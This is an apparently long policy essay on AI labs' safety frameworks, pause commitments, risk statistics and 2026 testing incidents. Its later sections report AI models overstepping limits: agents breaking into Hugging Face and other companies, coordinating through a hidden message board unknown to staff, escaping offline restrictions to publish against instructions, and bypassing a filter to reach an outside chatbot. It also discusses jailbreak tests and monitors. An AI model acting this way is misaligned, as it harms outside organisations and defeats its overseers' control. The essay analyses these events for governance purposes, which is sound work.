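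OpenAI gives no probability for "sufficiently minimize". Staff list the ways the harm could occur, match each one to safeguards, set a target for how well each safeguard should work, and assess the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then decides whether it is confident the safeguards are sufficient. Senior management can overrule the group, and a board committee oversees the process. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, objected that the framework's sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance and so committed the company to little.

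### The first Critical model

The framework was tested in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Before finishing its evaluations, the company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

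About three and a half weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. The company believed its safeguards now minimized the risk enough to release the model, which it did on 3 September.

Part of OpenAI's evidence came from tests of jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also built simulated tests designed to draw a model into attacking surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

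These are large improvements, but they do not show whether the remaining risk is small enough. If refusals were the only defence and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have a 51% chance of getting through at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.915⁸). OpenAI also uses other defences, including automatic filters and monitoring, so the true chance should be lower. The other result is similarly limited, because a model that passed 100 such tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to 3%, by the rule of three.

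It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development. Some training and testing of Astra continued in August under the new security requirements. A strict reader might say all of it should have stopped until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that the new requirements were that standard, or that the duty to halt began only when it confirmed the rating. Under the framework, OpenAI settles such questions itself.

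### What OpenAI is changing

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, with Astra's rating still undecided, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that much of the document dated from 2023.

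OpenAI had already changed some of its rules for training. It now wanted stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaved as intended. It also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This applies the "cannot rule out" rule to a single run. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the compute used by the work it covered.

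In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an aspiration and acknowledged that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard to match. The company was still working on a framework to turn these practices into formal rules.

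The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. Under these guidelines, labs should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this would block further progress. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from IT之家, several senior executives should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. If nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

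These guidelines come much closer to a conditional pause than the 2025 framework does, because the people who want to run the training must justify it. Each reviewer has a veto, so the most cautious one effectively sets the limit. This makes the process stricter, but the limit could change whenever a reviewer leaves. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thought that following them fully would be a huge improvement on current practice.

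OpenAI has begun to put some of this into effect. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report, describes a central system that can stop any research job within 35 seconds. Jobs in which a model acts as an agent need an approved safety justification. If the system breaks down, frontier research models stop until it is running again. By November, models needed one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company had also concluded that frontier training should have no live internet access.

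OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with California and European Union law, applies its risk assessments to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. The company's voluntary rules therefore cover more of the work before release than this document does.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are modeled on the grades of laboratory containment that biologists adopted at Asilomar and require stricter protections for more dangerous models. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's protections in place before a model needed them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, quote Anthropic describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy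 dangerous models without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy did not express those levels as probabilities.

The promise always had an exception. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version, in October 2024, broadened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would also have to press the US government to regulate the danger.

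On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. But it added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. The company published a report on the model's sabotage risk even though its policy did not require one.

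Two weeks later Anthropic released version 3, which dropped the commitment to pause. It also replaced AI R&D-4 with a higher threshold, at which AI would compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, uses the term "grey zone" for cases in which a lab cannot show whether a risk is low or high.

### What version 3 put in its place

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company promises to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The unconditional promises are fairly modest. Anthropic will keep at least its existing ASL-3 protections for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. These include filters, access controls and security for the model weights. If a model could carry out high-stakes sabotage, for instance by manipulating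 how its successors are trained, Anthropic will describe the model's abilities and how the company monitors them.

The stronger measures are now recommendations for the industry. One is that, at certain thresholds, a developer should have a "strong argument" that its work will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Another is security good enough to stop governments from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic says it will try to advance these measures but does not commit to adopting them on its own.

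The new policy also introduced two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals for security, alignment and other safety work. By April, Anthropic had met two of these goals, one of which was to launch ambitious security research projects. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explain why the company decided to keep developing and releasing them. They also cover unreleased models that could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones.

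Anthropic describes its Risk Reports as quantifying risk, but it does not have to stop if the figure is too high. Anthropic could conclude in a report that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptable and still carry on. Because the reports are published months apart, a training run or test could start and finish between two of them.

Later revisions made smaller changes. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this does not oblige it to pause. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

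Version 3 also removed all mention of cyber operations, a capability that Anthropic was still assessing and had never made a formal risk category. Five months later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

### Was it right to drop the promise?

Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, reacted badly to version 3 at first but came to see it more favourably. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic had broken a promise to pause, it would have faced public criticism and perhaps government action. An actual pause would have been a credible sign that the danger was serious. They doubted that a Risk Report with an alarming conclusion would have the same effect.

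Many people had thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Some now trust its other commitments less. Because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, Williams and Freund also worried that others would weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return.

Williams and Freund defend the change by comparing the three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would then fall behind less careful companies and lose its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but this would have given it a reason to claim that it was adding little to the risk even if it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. Williams and Freund, who had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, think the last option was best because honesty about constraints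 is better than a commitment the company would not keep.

They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged candour. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold means months of expensive delay, a lab has a strong reason to decide that it hasn't. Without the delay, staff can describe the danger more frankly. This is an advantage, but the delay also made the threshold matter. An outside body could decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, which would remove the conflict of interest but keep the pause.

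Version 3 does little to bring in such a body. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. The original version required outside review only if Anthropic had heavily redacted a report on a "highly capable" model, one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields important to international security. Anthropic argued that no well-established organisations existed to do broader reviews. Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic could help create them by promising to use them. They also thought it could have committed to a minimum budget for its safety goals, or to getting board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

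Version 3 of Anthropic's policy gives outsiders more information about risk but removes the company's conditional duty to pause. That exchange is sensible if Anthropic would never have paused. If there was a reasonable chance that it would have, the company gave up the part of the policy that could have stopped a dangerous experiment.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model is supposed to reach an "alert threshold" on early-warning tests before it reaches one of these levels. Staff must then write a response plan, which one or more company councils review and approve, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). In the September 2025 version of the framework, the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical level. It extended these reviews to large-scale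 internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. For training and testing before that point, the framework mainly calls for better security around the weights.

An alert threshold is a cautious way to handle uncertainty, since it requires a response before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. But Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's framework often used discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They also credited it as the only one of the twelve frameworks to cover all four kinds of risk they suggested: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research.

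Meta's 2025 framework starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the fully automated takeover of a large company's well-protected network, and works backwards to the ways AI might cause them. If a model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk, it stops development. If the model would only give significant help, Meta can continue development but does not release the model until it has reduced the risk. The bar for stopping is high because Meta has to conclude that the model makes the catastrophe possible, not just fail to rule it out.

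xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has published numerical acceptance criteria. Under its August 2025 framework, a model is acceptable for release if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on topics such as biological weapons. To address loss of control, the model must also lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. These numbers have the advantage that anyone with access to the tests can check them. But they are rates of bad behaviour in a test, and xAI has not shown how they relate to the probability of a disaster. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass. They are also criteria for release, so they do not restrict training or testing.

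Stelling and colleagues add that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose cyber test results exceeded the draft's thresholds. It released the model without publishing the test results it had promised.

### When rivals set the baseline

Several frameworks have marginal-risk clauses, which let a company judge a model by how much risk it adds beyond that already posed by competitors' models. A company might reasonably argue that withholding a safe model achieves nothing if a rival already offers an equally capable one with weaker safeguards.

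Small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose existing models create a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe each year, and a new model raises this to 1.1 in 100. That is only a tenth more than before, but it still adds a risk of 1 in 1,000. If ten companies each add the same amount, the total doubles to 2 in 100.

OpenAI can lower its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Two companies that both followed this clause could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, since neither could let its safeguards become weaker than the other's. But both could lower their safeguards nearly to the level of a reckless third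 company's.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards and allowed the company to lower them if rivals had weaker ones. Version 3 starts with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic will strengthen future ones if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival with more effective safeguards, provided the cost is similar. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's decision to proceed depends partly on marginal risk.

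Marginal-risk clauses make most sense for releasing a model that has close competitors. They do much less to justify the most dangerous research. A lab testing the world's most capable model has no comparable rival model, so the marginal risk is close to the total risk. A break-in during a test also harms its victims just as much even if another lab has already caused one.

### How the frameworks score

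Stelling and colleagues, mostly at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with lower marks for wording like "we may consider" than for firm promises. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups. One researcher scored the governance group, another scored the other three, and two more reviewed all the results.

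| Company | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

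The bottom row shows a hypothetical company that follows the best practice among its peers on every point. It would score three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting practices that others already use. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the commitment to pause, and OpenAI's score predates the 2026 changes.

The scores measure what companies have written down. A company could earn a high mark with thresholds that were far too lenient, or a low mark despite good practices it had not published. Some of the marks are also debatable. Another assessment, by AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it covered a wider range of safety work. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

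The highest score for analysing risks is lower than for any other group of criteria, and this group matters most for a conditional pause. It includes risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. A company gets some credit for describing this in words, for example as a scenario it would not allow. To meet the strictest criterion, it must give numbers for both the probability and the severity of harm. Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance overall, and none had published probabilities for the dangers in its risk models.

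Companies have some reason to stay vague, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. The state would find it much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to keep the yearly risk of a catastrophe "acceptable" than a promise to keep it below 1 in 100,000.

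## What if a risk can be shown to be neither low nor high?

A company may also be vague because it doesn't know how large the risk is. Karnofsky's main example of this grey zone is a decision Anthropic made in May 2025.

### Anthropic's biological safeguards

Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for any model that passed a threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for any model that staff had not yet shown to be far enough below it. Anthropic had decided that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need these safeguards, but it could not yet say that about Claude Opus 4. It therefore released Opus 4 with filters that block dangerous requests and answers about such weapons, and with more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. The company said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards, and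 that it might relax them if further tests were reassuring.

Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a person with good answers can still fail in the laboratory, so the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Nine months later, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) reported that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence of a high risk, despite extensive work that included a randomised trial.

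Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe that trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance, using a harmless virus, on tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

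The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on some smaller measures. About 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, and they were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

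The trial was too small for the effect it was meant to detect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A rough calculation suggests that a 90% chance would have required almost 900 participants. A trial that size would be expensive, but companies that raise tens of billions of dollars could easily afford it. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. They supplied the laboratory and the materials, and their volunteers had only four hours of training in using AI.

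Even a precise result would have left much of the risk unmeasured, because a laboratory trial can measure how much AI improves a novice's chance of success but not how many more people it leads to try. Suppose ten novices a year tried to make a biological weapon and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. The yearly risk would be about 1 in 10,000. If AI made each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the risk would rise to 1.4 in 10,000. If AI also led ten times as many people to try, it would be 14 in 10,000.

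By April 2026 Anthropic had a firmer view of what its models could do. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary, says the company judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. Given its safeguards, Anthropic still called the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible".

### Why a test often settles nothing

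Labs should expect to find fairly often that a risk is neither low nor high, even with decent tests. Suppose one in ten new models is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also flags 20% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test flags 80 of the dangerous models and 180 of the safe ones, so a flagged model has a 31% chance of being dangerous (80 ÷ 260). Of the 740 models that pass, 20 (2.7%) are dangerous.

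A lab that needs the probability that a model is dangerous to be below 1 in 1,000 can't proceed if it is 2.7%, while a model with a 31% chance of being dangerous is still probably safe. The test would have to catch about 99.3% of dangerous models for a pass to bring the probability below 1 in 1,000.

A second test helps if its errors differ from those of the first. Two independent alarms would raise the probability to 64%, and two independent passes would lower it to 0.7%. One alarm and one pass would leave it at 10%, where it started. If the second test uses much the same questions as the first, it adds very little.

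Tests also become less informative as models improve. Suppose models become so good at biology questions that the test now flags 95% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. A flag then raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to only 10.5%. Anthropic's quick biology tests had a similar problem, since nearly every new model did well on them.

The 10% starting figure is also a judgement. Someone who starts at 1% is at about 4% after an alarm, while someone who starts at 50% is still at 20% after a pass. So two experts can agree about the test and its result and still give a lab opposite advice.

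### Which mistake to risk

When the evidence is unclear, a lab needs a default rule. It can stop unless somebody shows that the work is safe, which would delay safe work, or proceed unless somebody shows that the work is dangerous, which would allow dangerous work to continue.

The table applies both rules to the 1,000 models above. A model counts as shown safe if its probability of being dangerous is below 1%, and as shown dangerous if that probability is above 50%.

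| Default rule | Independent tests | Safe models held back | Dangerous models that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop unless shown safe | One | 900 | 0 |
| Stop unless shown safe | Two | 324 | 4 |
| Proceed unless shown dangerous | One | 0 | 100 |
| Proceed unless shown dangerous | Two | 36 | 36 |

With one test, neither an alarm nor a pass is strong enough to overturn the default, so choosing the default in effect settles every decision in advance. A second test brings the two rules closer together, which is a good reason to spend money on better evidence whichever rule one prefers.

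The right default depends on how bad it is to run a dangerous model compared with holding back a safe one. With one test, stopping every model is better than running every model if the first mistake is on average more than nine times as bad as the second. If it is between 2.25 and 36 times as bad, the best of the three policies is to follow the test, stopping the 260 flagged models and running the rest. Above 36, the 20 dangerous models that the test misses would do too much harm, and the lab should stop everything. An experiment that might crash a customer's website probably falls between 2.25 and 36, while one that might start a pandemic is likely to be far above 36.

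In May 2025 Anthropic chose a less burdensome option than pausing and proceeded with extra safeguards. This makes good sense when the safeguards work well and impose little burden, but either condition can fail. At higher levels of capability, Anthropic's old policy pointed towards security strong enough to keep out government hackers. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could reach that in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar. In that case the lab must again choose between stopping and going ahead.

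The biological filters also had a large gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where people rate and correct its models, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges over eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself. A commentary on the disclosure, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low". A cautious default offers less protection than it seems to if nobody checks that the safeguards are on.

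If governments had the will to keep AI risk low, Karnofsky would support something like the American system for approving drugs, in which developers have to make the case that the risks are low. He does not defend "proceed unless shown dangerous" as a rule for the world, but he objects to one company binding itself to the stricter standard while others do not. He adds that a company that stopped when it could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high would have no convincing evidence of danger, and could seem to be raising a false alarm.

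One reader answered that the grey zone should make a lab more cautious. If nobody can measure the risk well enough to agree on it, the reader argued, no company can know which of its actions would be destructive, so dropping its red lines is a strange response. Karnofsky replied that a stricter commitment isn't necessarily safer, because pausing may not be the best way to reduce risk worldwide. His reply depends on what competitors would do, and gives no reason to think that an experiment is safer because its risk is hard to measure.

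### Does the knowledge come only from the risky work?

A more basic objection to waiting for a risk bound is that a conditional pause could amount to a permanent ban. This would happen if a lab could learn how dangerous an experiment is only by running it, but wasn't allowed to run it until it knew.

Karnofsky argues that a worldwide pause in 2023 would have deprived researchers of many chances to learn about AI safety, and would have reduced catastrophic risk hardly more than a pause at the later point implied by Anthropic's original policy. Oliver Habryka, one of his critics, replied that he would have supported an early pause mainly because it would have made later ones more likely. Both positions allow pausing one dangerous experiment now, since researchers could keep studying existing models.

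A lab can often learn about a dangerous experiment without running it. The simplest way is to work up to it in stages, as OpenAI did in 2026, when it held back its largest run and carried out smaller ones. But a smaller model may lack the ability that would make the larger one dangerous.

A lab can partly deal with this by training several models of increasing size and extending the trend. Extrapolation is fairly reliable for abilities that improve smoothly, but a dangerous ability may appear suddenly. Suppose a cyberattack has 50 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the attack in about 0.5% of attempts, rising to about 8% at 95% per step and about 61% at 99%. Researchers who counted only completed attacks would see almost no successes and then a sudden jump. If they measured each step, they could predict the jump, provided they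 had thought of that kind of attack.

Harmless stand-ins can be better still. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that could in principle inform a decision. One example is having a model guide an amateur through a safe task that is as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Such tests are slow and costly, so labs would use easier ones first. A model that fails a well-chosen easy test would almost certainly fail the hard one. The trial by Hong and colleagues, a partial version of this approach, taught researchers something about a dangerous skill without requiring anyone to make anything dangerous.

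Harmless substitute tasks work well for measuring laboratory skills, because working with harmless viruses requires many of the same techniques as working with harmful ones. They are less useful for predicting whether a model will misbehave, since it may behave differently when the consequences appear real.

If a lab can't predict what a model will try to do but has strong containment, it only needs to put an upper limit on the chance that the barriers fail. Researchers can test the barriers beforehand with human attackers and weaker models. A more capable model might still find a weakness that those tests missed, and containment doesn't reduce the risks of a model after its release.

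These methods answer the objection for a large share of capability research, unless the risk limit is so strict that no indirect evidence could satisfy it. They do not answer it for an experiment whose danger comes from an ability that no smaller model has and no safe task resembles. Building the first AI that can improve itself without human help might be such an experiment, and a pause on it might never end. But an experiment is not safe to run just because there is no other way to find out whether it would be catastrophic. The people at risk would have to accept an unknown danger or do without the result.

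Waiting would also remove one cause of the grey zone. Anthropic says its results remain ambiguous partly because more powerful models are available by the time a long study ends. The laboratory trial finished in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. A lab that held back its next model during such a study would at least have current evidence about its best one. But delaying every new model by eight months would be very expensive, so faster studies would be very valuable.

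### Pressure on the people who judge the risk

Karnofsky has described from the inside how the prospect of a pause discouraged candour at Anthropic. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, but he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

Even mild pressure of this kind could matter. If staff explained away a quarter of the alarms in the earlier example of 1,000 models, the lab would clear 40 dangerous models instead of 20, and a cleared model's chance of being dangerous would rise from 2.7% to 5%. Outsiders who suspected this would have good reason to trust every clean result less.

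Karnofsky's remedy was to drop the duty to pause. A critic who commented on his essay argued instead that a company is not fit to govern itself if the prospect of a pause tempts it to understate danger, and that the temptation will remain because safety will keep conflicting with commercial success. Karnofsky answered that the pressure was psychological and did not come from executives. He said that people often find it hard to admit they were wrong, and that this does not prove their organisation is badly governed.

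Karnofsky works for Anthropic, but his testimony about the pressure embarrasses the company, which makes it more believable. His preferred remedy suits Anthropic, so it deserves more scrutiny. The alternative is to keep the pause rule and have outsiders judge the thresholds.

A review by METR (2026) shows some of what outsiders can add. METR examined Anthropic's claim, in a February 2026 risk report, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so METR found that the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and had all given reassuring answers, as many as 17% of staff could have disagreed. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It criticised the framing of the questions and noted that AI could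 speed up research considerably before automating it completely.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. This later evidence helped METR judge the risk in May, but nobody could have used it to decide whether to release the model in February.

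The miscounted answer may have been a slip. But Anthropic published the report under the new policy, which imposed no duty to pause, and the analysis was still weak. The company's next report supports Karnofsky better. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing that summer's security incidents. The company had no plans to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, but it was not slowing development broadly. This was the candour Karnofsky had hoped for, although the incidents were already public.

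Relying on outside assessors also has problems. Another critic of the new policy could not imagine Anthropic obeying an assessor who told it never to deploy a model, and nothing in the policy would make it obey. Karnofsky worries that assessors might not be independent, because many Anthropic employees have friends in the small world of AI safety and may become major donors to the nonprofits that could do the reviews. A government body would avoid some of these ties, but he doubts that one would want to publicly judge a particular company.

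Assessors can correct a biased reading of the evidence, but they can't find an effect that a trial of 153 people is too small to detect. They would need a default rule as well. If they had a veto, they might use it too often, because the public would blame them for approving a model that caused a disaster, while hardly anyone would notice the benefits lost when they held back a safe one.

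## What happened when labs paused in 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work after their models broke into real computer systems during tests. Both companies published conditions for resuming it.

### Models that reached real systems

Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its systems in mid-July. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened. OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the agents, models that act on their own over many steps, had worked together for months beforehand. The agents had left each other notes on a message board that no employee knew about.

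OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. At the time of the break-in, the models were evidently being tested without those safeguards, as is usual in such tests.

Other labs then disclosed incidents. On 30 July Anthropic announced three incidents it had found among 141,006 evaluation runs. On 5 August Meta said its Muse model had hacked another company because a mistake by Irregular, an outside testing firm, had given the model internet access. On 18 September Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

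Anyone who had estimated the risk from the public record in June would have counted none of these incidents, although Google's had already happened.

### OpenAI's summer pauses

OpenAI had paused one model before it announced the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this internal model, which was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture in May. In one test, staff asked it to find a faster way to train a small language model and to post the results only on the company's internal chat. They had based the test on a public contest whose rules required entrants to publish on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model followed the contest rules instead and spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions meant to keep it offline.

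OpenAI quickly closed the public entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record-breaking entries cited it. The leak seems to have been harmless, but OpenAI could not undo it.

After several incidents of this kind, OpenAI suspended internal use of the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. One missed command would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, but it timed out. Grading such an action only by the harm it caused makes the remaining risk look smaller.

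The Hugging Face break-in led to a much wider halt. OpenAI immediately stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided job by job which could resume. For two weeks, it halted reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. At the Black Hat security conference in early August, staff said the company was also slowing its testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

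OpenAI announced its halt to reinforcement learning on 18 August, after the halt had ended. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products were continuing. A significant number of jobs involving Astra, its first potentially Critical model, had yet to move to more isolated systems, with safety and alignment research due to move first. The company restarted the largest run on 28 August.

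It is not entirely clear what triggered all this, but the break-in and the concerns about Astra probably both contributed. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

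OpenAI's new rules gave staff 30 minutes to dismiss a top-priority alert before pausing the activity. But the monitoring system could take up to 30 minutes to raise the alert, so a model might keep going for an hour even if everything worked. The monitoring also added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Astra's release was delayed by some weeks, which an OpenAI spokesperson attributed partly to the pause and partly to extra safety work.

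### Anthropic's case against pausing

Anthropic, by contrast, argued on 14 August that a pause was unnecessary as long as the safeguards for its most capable models were followed. It set out these safeguards in a 186-page risk report. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, the company said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

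There was some reason to treat the two companies differently. OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed environment, while Anthropic's had used an internet connection that people had left open by mistake. Closing a connection is easier than containing a model that tries to escape. But the open connection does not explain why Claude attacked real companies once it was online, and Anthropic had just raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low".

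Anthropic's argument against a broad halt also depended on the safeguards being in use, and the company's biological filters had already turned out to have a large gap. Anthropic did suspend some tests and some higher-risk training environments that summer.

### The September halt

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It got past a faulty filter and consulted an outside chatbot without permission, but never identified the person. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run still continued for about two and a half hours, because an automatic stop failed and staff were confused about what had happened.

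Monitoring therefore detected the problem faster than OpenAI's August rules required, but the stop took far longer. A risk estimate that equated detection with prevention would not have included this delay.

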